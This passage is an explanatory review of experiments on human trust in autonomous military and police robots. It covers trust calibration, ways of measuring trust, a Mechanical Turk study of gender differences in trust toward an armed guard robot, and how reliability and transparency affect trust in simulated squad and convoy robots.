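# Trust in autonomous robots among soldiers and police: what experiments show about calibration, gender and over-trust

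## What trust in a robot means and how it is measured

Researchers who study trust in autonomous robots examine when people are willing to depend on machines that carry out tasks without a person controlling every step, and whether that willingness matches what the machines can do. Much of the early work dealt with autopilots and factory controllers, but the subject now also concerns armed forces and police, who are starting to work with robots that patrol, search, keep watch and sometimes carry weapons. Both also use decision-support systems, which are software that recommends an identification, a target or an action to a person who decides.

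Soldiers and police officers can rely on a robot too much or too little, and either mistake can kill. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and the operator accepts this, the aircraft's crew may die. If a robot correctly flags a buried bomb and the patrol leader ignores the warning, the patrol walks onto it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes civilian examples of both errors. Pilots failed to take over from an autopilot while it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of using them. Official policy that calls for human judgment over the use of force helps only if the human can tell when to rely on the machine.

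### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from a management research paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. A person takes a risk only when they act on that willingness.

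Trustworthiness means the qualities that would justify trust, and Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of these to three. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish gain. Integrity is sticking to principles that person finds acceptable. Any one can be missing when the others are present, as with a mentor who is brilliant and honest but doesn't much care what happens to you. Because ability is specific to a domain, asking whether you trust someone also requires asking what you trust them to do. A robot that is good at finding mines, for example, may be very bad at telling a farmer from a fighter.

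This model may not apply to machines as it does to colleagues. It was designed for trust in another party who seems to act with a will of their own. Under the model, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. A robot falls somewhere between the weather and a person. Lee and See adapted the model to machines, proposing that people judge a machine by its performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to thirty ways of measuring trust, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) accept that machines have ability but are more doubtful about integrity and benevolence. A soldier who rates a robot's benevolence on a questionnaire may therefore be rating the people who built it or sent it.

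Reliance is the behaviour of using a robot or following its advice, and it can differ from trust. For example, one corporal may trust a robot that searches roads for buried bombs but go without it because the column is in a hurry and nobody has ten minutes to set it up. Another may distrust the robot but walk behind it because the lieutenant ordered it and the engineers are elsewhere. Trustworthiness depends on how well the robot works. If rain has got into the sensor and the robot misses half the bombs it passes over, it is less trustworthy even though neither corporal knows.

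Soldiers often have reasons other than trust for using a robot or not using it. Lee and See mention lack of time as a reason why people don't use automation they trust, and Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate without trust when somebody powerful backs the arrangement. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that a person takes a risk if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. If that is right, a soldier whose opinion of a robot stays the same might use it in an exercise and refuse it under fire. The evidence that Kohn and colleagues cite points that way, since people rely on themselves when the risk is high.

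### Calibrated trust

The goal is for people to trust a machine as much as its capabilities warrant, which Lee and See call calibrated trust. Over-trust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and under-trust is trust that falls short of them. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, quantify calibration by comparing the user's estimate of the chance that the machine will succeed with the actual chance.

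Suppose a robot classifies vehicles as military or civilian and is right 80% of the time, so it makes 20 errors in every 100 classifications. A user who believes it is right 95% of the time expects only 5 errors, and will tend to stop checking the robot's answers and accept them even when they contradict what the user sees. A user who believes it is right 60% of the time expects 40 errors, and will tend to repeat work unnecessarily and reject correct answers.

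Whether either belief does harm depends on how well the user does the job without the robot, which is why Okamura and Yamada's working definition includes the user's own accuracy and confidence in it. Suppose that both users know their own accuracy, and that each must either accept the robot's verdicts or do the whole job alone.

- If both are right 90% of the time unaided, the over-truster hands the job to the robot, because 95 beats 90, and ends up with 20 errors per hundred instead of 10. The under-truster keeps the job and loses nothing, despite being wrong about the robot.
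- If both are right 70% of the time unaided, the under-truster suffers. For this user 70 beats 60, so they work alone and make 30 errors instead of 20, while the over-truster happens to do the right thing.

In this simple setting, a wrong estimate hurts when the user's own accuracy lies between the estimate and the truth.

An average reliability of 80% can also hide large differences between conditions. If a robot is right 95% of the time by day and 65% at night, a user who trusts it "80%" around the clock trusts it too little by day and too much at night. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle that drives well on highways and worse in cities. Okamura and Yamada tested a similar situation with 116 people recruited online, who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. The drone's automatic inspection was right 90% of the time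 in good weather and 50% in bad. An on-screen indicator showed the drop the whole time, yet over-trusting participants who got no further prompt did not change their behaviour. Simple warnings that appeared when someone was over-using the automatic mode changed people's choices.

In *Trusting machine intelligence*, a review of military uses written at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Michael Mayer (2023) notes that operators often over-trust machines at first, expecting them to work perfectly, then go straight to trusting them too little after seeing errors.

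### Four outcomes of advice

When a machine gives advice, the advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or rejects it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion can lead here) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (automation bias leads here) | Correct override |

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automation, by following its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag. Michael Mayer describes a study in which pilots used a computer that recommended how to respond to icing. They did better than pilots without it when its advice was correct, and worse when it was wrong.

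Algorithm aversion means rejecting sound advice because it comes from an algorithm, or trusting it less than the same advice from a person. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists other reasons people reject advice, such as confidence that they can decide well without it. A soldier who overrules a robot's correct warning has under-relied on it, but to show algorithm aversion, a researcher would have to give soldiers the same warning from a person and find that more of them accept it.

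Rejecting advice can lead to worse decisions, even though it feels vigilant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right 75% of the time, so participants who followed every recommendation would have been right in 75% of cases. Instead, they followed good advice or overrode bad advice in 62% to 67% of cases, depending on how much information the software showed them. Their overrides introduced an error more than twice as often as they corrected one. The extra information changed how often people followed the advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

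There is a catch in the table, which is that "rejected" means something only if the person first disagreed with the advice. The same goes for "followed". If a gunner already thinks a vehicle is hostile and the software then labels it hostile, the gunner's final answer carries no information about reliance. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, therefore had 46 online participants diagnose fictitious patients before seeing the software's advice and again afterwards, and counted only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed. They used two ratios from earlier work:

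- Reliance on the machine when it is right: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched.
- Reliance on oneself when the machine is wrong: of the cases where the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Ideally, both ratios equal 1. For example, a trainee labels 100 vehicles as friend or enemy, sees the software's label for each, and answers again. On 60 vehicles, the trainee's first answer matched the software's. On 30, the trainee was wrong and the software was right, and the trainee switched 18 times, a ratio of 18/30 = 0.6. On the other 10, the trainee was right and the software was wrong, and the trainee kept the original answer 7 times, a ratio of 7/10 = 0.7. The final answers match the software's on 81 vehicles, so a researcher who recorded only those answers would report that the trainee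 followed the software 81% of the time, even though its advice changed the trainee's answer on only 21 vehicles.

### Ways of measuring trust

The most common way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of how unsettlingly humanlike machines affect trust, covers 46 studies that used self-report alone and 7 that also measured behaviour. Questionnaires are cheap and fit almost any experiment, including ones where participants only watch a robot on video, as in a study of an armed security robot. They can also measure willingness, which nobody can observe directly. But the results depend heavily on the wording. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used one scale that asks what percentage of the time the robot was reliable and another with the item "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A soldier could easily rate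 the same robot well on one scale and badly on the other. Kohn and colleagues also found that researchers most often used a scale they had made up themselves, often a single question, which makes results hard to compare.

Stated trust and behaviour generally rise together, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, but the strength of the link varies widely, and sometimes there is no link. For example, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it.

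So researchers also watch whether people hand over a task, take back control, or stop to double-check. This behaviour is closer to what matters in the field, but it is an imperfect measure of trust too. Kohn and colleagues warn that an overloaded operator may leave the machine running because they have no attention to spare, and that an operator with too little to do may check everything. What the machine displays can also change behaviour. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) paid online participants to play a ten-round search-and-rescue game in which they decided, without seeing the robot's results, whether to add them to the team's score. In one version the robot performed well every round but then displayed a message predicting its own failure, and the number of people accepting its results fell from 23 to 13. These numbers are small and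 preliminary, but a researcher who assumed that reliance reflected the robot's past performance would have misread them. Sanneman and Shah recommend using a questionnaire and a behavioural measure together, which seems right.

Recording whether people change their minds after advice, as in the example of the trainee, isolates the effect of the advice better than watching overall use. Most of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer before and after seeing the advice. But this method is less realistic. Having to commit to an answer first may make people more careful or more stubborn, and an operator whose display shows the target and its label together may never form a separate first opinion.

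Implicit tests are meant to measure attitudes that people are unwilling or unable to report. Participants typically sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and researchers compare their speed when robots share a response key with "safe" words and when they share one with "dangerous" words. This might detect unease that a soldier wouldn't admit to in front of comrades, but a mental association is very different from a decision to rely on a robot. Brain recordings are also an indirect measure of trust. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) recorded people watching a simulated algorithm make mistakes. One late brain response was larger when the algorithm was right 90% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. The difference could reflect surprise as much as trust, and the researchers acknowledge that no known brain signal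 is specific to trust in automation.

Many robot experiments also use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. This lets researchers test reactions to abilities that no robot yet has, show every participant the same behaviour, and choose when the robot makes a mistake. The results show how people treat a machine they believe to be autonomous, but not how often a real one would fail. Scripted mistakes may also look more human than real ones, and so be more forgivable or easier to spot. The method fails if participants realise that a person is controlling the robot.

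### Who takes part

Lee and See report that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did, so a student's behaviour may be a poor guide to a soldier's. Yet 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, mostly on tasks from education, business and leisure.

Serving soldiers give the most direct evidence about combat, since they know the job, the equipment and what it is like to act under orders. But nobody runs experiments during combat. Michael Mayer cites a warning by the scholars Heather Roff and David Danks that it may matter whether soldiers get to know a machine in low-risk basic training or in exercises that simulate a battlefield. Cadets, who are studying at a military academy to become officers, share some of the soldiers' training and will later command units that use these machines. Most of them have not yet had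 to face the consequences of a bad decision, so they are better evidence about how new officers start out than about how experienced ones decide.

Police officers make real decisions about force, but they work among civilians and under different rules from soldiers. Their answers probably apply better to a soldier at a checkpoint than to an air-defence crew.

Students and paid online participants are easy to recruit in large numbers, and researchers can randomly assign them to different versions of a robot, which is the best way to find out whether a feature causes people to trust the robot more. But the levels of trust measured in these groups don't carry over to soldiers. If 40% of online participants follow a wrong recommendation, there is no reason to expect 40% of gun crews to do the same. A difference between two versions of the robot is more likely to hold among soldiers, unless training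 or fear changes how they respond to the feature being tested.

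## Gender and trust in an armed security robot

Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, showed 200 people a video of an armed guard robot and found that the women trusted it slightly more than the men did. Several of the researchers worked at US Air Force and Navy laboratories, but the participants were members of the public recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. At the time, the researchers knew of no other study of gender and trust in robots that can harm people.

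A gap in trust between women and men is harder to interpret than a difference between two versions of a robot, because researchers can randomly assign participants to a robot but not to a gender. The women and men who signed up may also have differed in age, experience with robots or reasons for doing online surveys, and any of these differences could produce a gap in trust.

### What the participants saw and rated

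Before watching the video, participants read that the robot guarded an entrance, that visitors needed a valid badge, and that the robot could use a non-lethal weapon after giving a warning. The weapon was a variant of a laser dazzler, a bright light that soldiers use to drive people back from secure gates. The video lasted about two minutes, and participants could replay it as often as they liked.

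In the video, three men approach the robot. It asks for identification, speaking in a male voice and showing text on a screen. It clears two of them and gestures towards the door, but refuses the third and tells him to go to the main security facility. He looks confused and comes closer, and the robot gives a final warning. Still confused, he moves in to scan his badge again. The robot signals that force is authorised and fires a high-intensity strobe light at him. He covers his eyes and moves away. The researchers designed the scene so that viewers could not be sure whether the robot or the man was at fault.

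Participants then rated ten statements about trust, such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation," which were meant to measure their willingness to be vulnerable to the robot. Four of these came from a scale by Mayer and colleagues and were reworded for a robot. Another 17 statements covered the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. Participants also rated how much they would want such a robot in eleven places, from their own home to a forward operating base (a military outpost close to the fighting). All of these answers are stated attitudes, since participants never had to approach the robot or decide whether to leave it in charge of a gate.

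| | Women's average | Men's average | Chance that a random woman outscores a random man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.89 | 3.39 | 60% |
| Ability | 4.73 | 4.30 | 58% |
| Benevolence | 3.11 | 2.62 | 59% |
| Integrity | 4.18 | 3.99 | No significant difference |

### How big the difference is

The percentages in the table come from the Mann-Whitney test that Gallimore and colleagues used, which compares ranks instead of averages. If every woman in the study is paired with every man, the test's statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the man gave the higher score, with ties counting as half.

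The sample was 63% male, or 126 men and 74 women, which gives 126 × 74 = 9,324 possible pairs of one man and one woman. The Mann-Whitney U for trust was 3,752, so the man scored higher in 3,752 / 9,324 = 40% of pairs and the woman in the other 60%. These group sizes reproduce the published z-score of −2.30, and moving even one person from one group to the other gives a different z-score.

Someone who was shown a man and a woman and always guessed that the woman trusted the robot more would be right six times in ten, compared with five if gender made no difference. The published effect size, r = 0.16, means that gender accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's rankings. The standard deviation of the men's scores was 1.48, about three times the 0.50 gap between the men's and women's averages. The gap is also uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published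 averages runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

Saying that the women "trusted" the robot is also a bit misleading. Gallimore and colleagues report that trustworthiness was rated from 1 to 7, but they do not give the range for trust. If trust was rated on the same scale, both averages were below the midpoint of 4, so the typical woman was slightly unwilling to rely on the robot and the typical man a little more unwilling. Both groups rated the robot's ability above the midpoint and its benevolence well below it, which seems reasonable because the robot did its job by blinding a confused visitor.

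The meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* pools the results of experiments with 76,142 participants on how consumers respond to AI. On average, participants responded somewhat negatively. They responded most negatively to AI with a body, such as robots, and more negatively to AI in some areas, including public safety, than in business.

The gender gap could well be a fluke. The z-scores correspond to p-values of about 0.02 for trust, 0.04 for benevolence and 0.05 for ability. Each is low enough to count as significant on its own, but the researchers ran four such tests, which raises the chance that at least one would come out significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, requires a p-value below 0.0125 when there are four tests, and none of the three is that low. The researchers had predicted that women would trust the robot more, and if only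 differences in the predicted direction count, the p-values can be halved. Trust then just passes, at 0.011. But the earlier research behind that prediction was mixed and could also have been used to support the opposite one. The result is worth following up, but it remains tentative until another study replicates it.

Women and men differed in how much they trusted the robot, but they wanted the military to use it to a similar degree. On a scale from 1 to 5, women rated their desire to see it at a military installation at 3.41 and men at 3.48. For a forward operating base, women averaged 3.33 and men 3.21. The difference on the combined military scale was not significant. Both groups preferred military uses to public ones by a wide margin.

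Women were significantly more willing than men to accept the robot in only two of the eleven places, hospitals (2.64 against 2.26) and college campuses (2.78 against 2.44). Even there, the averages for both women and men were on the unwilling side of the scale. With eleven comparisons and no correction, chance alone would produce about one false positive in every two such studies, so these two differences are weak evidence too.

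### Whether the women over-trusted the robot

The experiment can't show that women over-trust armed robots, because nobody knows how well this robot performed. If it wrongly rejects one valid badge in ten thousand, the men's trust scores look too low, but if it wrongly rejects one in ten, the women's scores look too high, and perhaps the men's do too. Viewers saw it deal with three visitors, so they could have learned very little about its error rate even if the third case had been clear.

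The video also mixes two decisions that a person could trust to different degrees: whether a badge is valid, and whether to use force on someone who stays after a warning. The robot might read every badge correctly and still be wrong to dazzle a man who has misunderstood an instruction and threatens nobody. A participant who was asked about relying on "the robot" had to combine both decisions in one answer, and women and men may have combined them differently.

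Researchers could test whether women or men were better calibrated by making two versions of the video and showing each participant one. In the first, the third man's badge has expired and he ignores clear instructions. In the second, his badge is valid and the robot's scanner is broken. Suppose the women's average trust was 4.5 with the working scanner and 3.0 with the broken one, while the men's was 3.8 and 3.3. The women would be better calibrated, because they trusted the robot more than the men did when it worked and less when it failed. The opposite pattern is just as possible, and researchers can't tell which is true from the single ambiguous video.

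### Why women might have trusted it more

Gallimore and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them, because every participant saw the same robot treat the same three men in the same way. Some of the explanations can still be checked against the study's other numbers or other experiments.

The robot had a male voice, and people may respond better to a robot of the other gender. Gallimore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants found such a robot more credible, trustworthy and engaging. But in *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2018), participants worked through tasks with a male or female robot advisor, and whether its gender matched theirs made no significant difference to how often they let it choose for them (p = 0.76).

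*Trusting Robocop* also gives two incompatible accounts of that study's findings on "reactance", the annoyance people feel when someone tries to steer them. According to the introduction, women and men felt more of it towards a robot of the opposite gender. According to the discussion, women felt less of it towards a male robot. Only the second account would help explain why women trusted a male-voiced guard.

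A robot's gender can affect trust. In one of the experiments in *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction*, participants who did a mental task with a female robot assistant rated their trust in it at 6.77 out of 9, compared with 5.97 for those who had a male one. This result concerns the robot's gender and does not by itself imply that women and men would react differently to the same robot. It also may not apply to guard robots, since many people think of guarding as a man's job.

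The visitors were also all men, including the one the robot dazzled. Gallimore and colleagues suggest that this may have made the danger more vivid to male viewers and lowered their trust. If so, the gap reflects lowered trust among men rather than unusually high trust among women, and it might close or reverse if the robot dazzled a woman. The ratings don't settle the matter. Men who imagined themselves in the visitor's place might mark the robot down more for benevolence than for ability, but the gap in benevolence (0.49) was barely larger than the gap in ability (0.43). Re-shooting the video with a female visitor would settle the question and would cost little.

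Fear of crime is another possible explanation. Women report a higher perceived risk of crime than men and feel less able to defend themselves, so they may welcome an impartial robot guard. If so, women should have been keener than men to have the robot in a high-crime neighbourhood, but their average was 2.70 and men's was 2.76. Women were more interested than men in having the robot on a college campus, which fits the explanation better, but the high-crime neighbourhood is the more natural test.

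Women may be more forgiving when somebody breaks their trust. Gallimore and colleagues draw on an experiment in which players received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Money they passed on tripled, and the partner then either returned half or kept everything. The partner was really a computer program, which returned half for four rounds and then kept everything for two. In the last round, women were more likely than men to keep trusting it. In a second version, where the program kept everything in the first three rounds, women were also more willing to start trusting again.

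Women's trust may have fallen less if viewers saw the strobe light as a breach of trust. But nobody measured trust before the strobe went off, so the women could equally have started with more trust and lost just as much. The explanation also depends on viewers blaming the robot, and the published results include no measure of blame. The players thought a person had taken their money, and forgiving that person is quite different from judging a machine that may have followed its rules correctly.

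The remaining suggestions contradict each other, as Gallimore and colleagues acknowledge. One is that women see robots as more machine-like than men do, and so as less likely to exploit them. Another is that men judge a robot by how well it does the task, while women judge its social behaviour, and this robot gave polite instructions and a warning before it used force. If the second suggestion were right, women and men should also have differed on the robot's integrity, since a robot that warns people before it acts is keeping to a principle. But integrity is the one quality on which they did not differ significantly.

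### Personality and beliefs about automation

Part of an apparent gender difference in trust could come from traits that happen to be more common among the women in a sample. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed 316 people from Mechanical Turk a two-minute video in which a security robot used a non-lethal device on one of three people. They then related each viewer's trust to their personality and to two beliefs about machines. The beliefs were that automated systems are nearly perfect ("high expectations") and that a system is no good if it makes a single mistake ("all-or-none" thinking).

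Each of the two beliefs helped to predict trust, as did the personality trait of agreeableness (being cooperative and considerate), even after the researchers took the others into account. Agreeableness, high expectations and intellect (curiosity about ideas) also predicted how much people wanted such robots in public and military settings.

High expectations probably matter when the video is ambiguous, because someone who thinks machines hardly ever fail will tend to conclude that the confused man did something wrong. Their trust then comes from a belief they held before the robot did anything, which is a poor basis for calibration. This belief is much more useful to an instructor than gender is, because an instructor can change it by showing people how often the machine fails.

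Personality does not reliably predict trust either, since different studies link trust to different traits. In *Trusting the Machine*, a survey of 114 students, those who scored higher on conscientiousness or neuroticism were less inclined to trust AI, and women and men did not differ significantly. The survey asked about AI in general, and students who are comfortable with chatbots may well feel differently about an armed robot.

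### Other comparisons of women and men

*Gender Differences in Human Trust and Contextual Perception of Robots* (Rao, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) comes closest to repeating the question with a security robot, though an unarmed one. In the study, 66 women and 66 men read short descriptions of four robots: a home-care robot, a tutor, a factory robot and a security patrol robot that gives guidance and reports hazards. After each description, they rated from 1 to 7 how safe and comfortable they would feel with the robot (affective trust) and how competent and reliable they thought it was (cognitive trust).

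Women reported slightly more affective trust in the patrol robot than men did (4.55 against 4.30) and slightly less cognitive trust (5.01 against 5.25), but neither difference was significant. Women did report more affective trust in the home-care robot, and men reported more cognitive trust in the tutor and the factory robot. The tutor result looks doubtful, because Rao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.041, but a simple comparison of their published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.12.

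This does not refute Gallimore and colleagues. With 66 people in each group, a study would miss a gap as large as theirs about half the time. The difference in affective trust in the patrol robot has a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7, which includes both zero and the half-point gap from the checkpoint video. But the two studies' results for ability conflict, because women rated the armed guard as more capable than men did, while men, if anything, rated the patrol robot as more competent than women did.

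Rao and colleagues also conclude that women trust robots more overall because they see them as warmer and less threatening. But women and men have the same average trust score, 5.21, across both kinds of trust and all four robots. The explanation may still hold for feelings of comfort.

In other civilian studies the direction of the difference depends on what the researchers asked:

- In the experiment by Ghazali and colleagues, men reported more trusting beliefs about the robot advisor than women did. Women let it choose for them somewhat more often, though not significantly so. Gallimore and colleagues cite the behaviour as support for their own finding, but they measured stated attitudes, and on stated attitudes the two studies point in opposite directions.
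- In *Exercising with Baxter*, people did physical exercises with a large robot, and women agreed more strongly than men that they trusted it. They also agreed more strongly with eight other favourable statements about it, and reported more pain. Some of the gap may therefore come from women choosing higher numbers in general. (That wouldn't explain the checkpoint study so easily, because there the women's ratings for military use were no higher than the men's.)
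- Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. According to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, women were more sceptical of AI than men, partly because of differences in attitudes to risk and in exposure to the technology. Northeastern University's *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) adds that the gap appeared only when the economic outcome was uncertain.

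The last of these makes it hard to state a general rule. The checkpoint video was designed to be uncertain, but women were less sceptical than men. Presumably, worrying about what AI will do to one's job has little to do with judging a guard robot, and "trust in AI" is too broad a label to cover both.

Meta-analyses do not support a general rule about gender and trust. Hancock and colleagues (2011) pooled earlier experiments on trust in robots. According to Gallimore and colleagues' summary, the robot's performance influenced trust most, and far fewer studies had looked at differences between people. A later meta-analysis, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the situation all helped to predict trust. But an effect for personal characteristics as a whole doesn't show that gender contributes to it. Gallimore and colleagues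 also cite a 2015 review of trust in automation, which found that the few studies of gender had conflicting results.

### Evidence from military samples

The most relevant result from a military setting shows no gender difference, though it concerns advice on a screen. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared West Point cadets with members of the public on an aircraft identification task. It examined when people switched to a wrong answer because an algorithm recommended it, so it measured automation bias in actual decisions rather than in ratings of a video.

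In the main statistical model, the coefficient for being female was 0.071, with a standard error nearly three times as large (0.201), so there was no sign of a difference in either direction. In a second version of the model, women followed the wrong advice 0.9 percentage points more often than men, with a confidence interval from about 4 points less often to 6 points more often. A large gender gap is therefore unlikely in this task, but the study could have missed a modest one.

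The estimate is very weak evidence about women in uniform. It comes from 870 trials by cadets and civilians combined, and only 28% of the cadets were women. Cadets supplied about a quarter of the study's trials overall. If they supplied the same share of these 870, female cadets account for around 60 of them. The model also assumes that being female has the same effect in both groups, so it would not show a difference that existed only among cadets. The estimate covers only responses to wrong advice, so women and men could still differ in how often they reject correct advice.

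*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested how Israeli military personnel respond to strikes recommended by AI. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, wrote that men approved more strikes. A blog comment is weak evidence, and even if the comment is accurate, men may have approved more strikes for reasons other than greater trust in AI.

Suppose men approve 70% of strikes when a human analyst recommends them and 60% when an AI does, while women approve 50% and 40%. The men approve more strikes in both cases, but approval is 10 points lower in both groups when the AI makes the recommendation. These men are more willing to strike, but they don't trust AI more than the women do. To show a gender difference in trust, researchers would have to find a larger drop from analyst to AI in one gender than in the other.

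None of these studies adequately compares servicewomen with servicemen on trust in an armed robot. An adequate comparison would need more women than military samples usually contain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the checkpoint study, researchers would need about 130 women and 130 men. The West Point sample had 236 cadets, about 66 of them women.

### Whether gender should guide selection or training

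An armed force should not use gender to choose who works with armed robots. Even if the checkpoint result is real and holds among soldiers, a commander who always picked a woman over a man to get the more trusting candidate would be wrong four times in ten. A commander also has little apparent reason to want the more trusting candidate, because the job calls for someone who relies on the robot when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. No study described above shows that women or men are better at this.

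Commanders can test for that skill directly. Each candidate could work through a few dozen cases with the actual robot, including some the robot gets wrong, while an instructor records when the candidate goes along with it and when they step in. Commanders would learn more about a particular soldier from an hour of this than from the soldier's gender. They would also identify the men who trust the robot too much, whom a rule based on the average woman would miss.

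The case for training men and women separately is no better. Everyone who will work with a robot needs to know how often it fails and under what conditions, especially soldiers who believe that machines are nearly perfect. Gender matters more when developers test the robot. If they test it only on men, with a male voice and male visitors, they won't find out whether women at a real checkpoint understand its warnings and respond in time.

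## Reliability, stated intentions and explanations in robot teammates

A robot's mistakes seem to affect trust much more than whether the person working with it is a woman or a man. Designers can't prevent every mistake, so many hope to keep trust at the right level through transparency, meaning how much a robot shows of its reasons, data and confidence. In experiments so far, performance has usually affected trust more than transparency has. But what a robot tells people about itself can also change their trust, sometimes in ways its performance doesn't justify.

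### A squad robot that makes mistakes

In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) had people look out for targets while watching a simulated infantry squad cross a training course with a small ground robot, the Autonomous Squad Member. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the simulated soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misread an event and did the wrong thing. The participants rated the robot as observers and never had to rely on it.

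In every version, the robot showed what it was doing, why, and what result it expected. In the more transparent version, it also showed the logic behind its decisions. Because even the less transparent version explained a fair amount, the experiment can't show how people would react to a robot that showed none of this information.

Errors lowered trust whether or not the robot showed its logic. After seeing an error, people expected the robot to be less reliable even if it made no more mistakes. Their ratings slowly recovered, but they stayed less sure of their own judgement of the robot. Showing its logic raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Neither the robot's reliability nor showing its logic changed how well people spotted targets or how hard they found the work.

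Wright and colleagues say that every participant watched both a reliable and an unreliable robot, but the Army Research Laboratory, describing the same experiment, compares participants who saw an error with participants who never did. If everyone watched both, some participants may have rated the reliable robot lower because they had seen an error earlier.

A lasting drop in trust can be reasonable. Suppose an observer starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for a robot. After seeing *s* successes in *n* events, the observer should estimate the chance of success next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

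- Ten successes in ten events give 11/12, or 92%. Nine in ten give 10/12, or 83%.
- If both robots then handle 20 more events without a mistake, the estimates become 31/32 (97%) and 30/32 (94%).

The gap shrinks but does not close, roughly as in the Army's study. The observer should also be less certain after a mixed record than after a perfect one. Seeing the robot's reasoning should change this only if it helps the observer predict which situations the robot will get wrong.

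Recent work repeats the conclusion that a robot's performance affects trust most, but adds little independent evidence for it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a review of military human-robot interaction, relies on the 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), reliability accounted for 17% of the variation in trust, and transparency accounted for 8%, but the 2,430 runs involved no human participants. The simulated teammates followed rules the researchers had programmed, so the ranking partly reflects those rules.

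### Robots that read sensors and robots that read people

Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, tested whether people trust a robot differently when it judges human motives instead of physical objects. In the experiment, 118 psychology students at an American university each played a soldier travelling ahead of a convoy through a simulated town. At each of 24 stops, they looked around for about 20 seconds, and then an unseen robot texted them whether the place was safe or threatening, and why.

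Half of the students always got a physical reason, such as the shape of a weapon on an X-ray, while the others got a psychological one, such as facial temperatures that suggested stress. Students then rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the robot's assessment and how likely they would be to act on its recommendation. These ratings are stated attitudes, since the journey continued whatever the students answered.

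Trust averaged about 4 when the robot's assessment matched how the place looked and about 2.5 when it didn't. The kind of reason the robot gave made no significant difference to trust overall. The physical reason led to more trust when the robot reported a threat at a peaceful-looking bus stop, but that result came from a single scene and could be a quirk.

The minor effects of transparency here are unsurprising. Both groups got a reason at every stop, so there was no comparison with a robot that gave none. Students also saw the two kinds of reason as fairly similar, rating how psychological the robot's judgement was at 3.24 out of 5 in one group and 2.81 in the other. They never learned whether the robot was right, so they could check its verdict only against what they saw.

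It is sensible, up to a point, to trust a robot's surprising verdicts less. Suppose 2% of quiet streets contain a threat, and the robot flags 90% of real threats and 10% of safe places. In 1,000 quiet streets it will flag 18 real threats and 98 safe places, so its warnings will be right about 16% of the time. If half the streets contained a threat, the same robot's warnings would be right 90% of the time.

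A 16% chance of a bomb is still enough reason to stop a convoy, so a soldier on a quiet street should act on the warning even with little confidence in it. The students' two ratings, however, rose and fell together across the scenes. A robot is most useful when it detects something a soldier can't see, and the students in this experiment would have had little trust in such warnings.

Students' earlier attitudes to robots were much more closely related to their trust when the robot was judging people's motives. Before the task, they had read scenarios about robots that judge emotions and intentions, and rated their confidence in those robots. That confidence correlated at 0.42 with trust in the motive-reading robot and −0.10 with trust in the sensor-reading one. Squaring these correlations shows that it accounted for 18% of the differences in trust in the first case and 1% in the second. For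 general willingness to rely on a robot partner, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.07.

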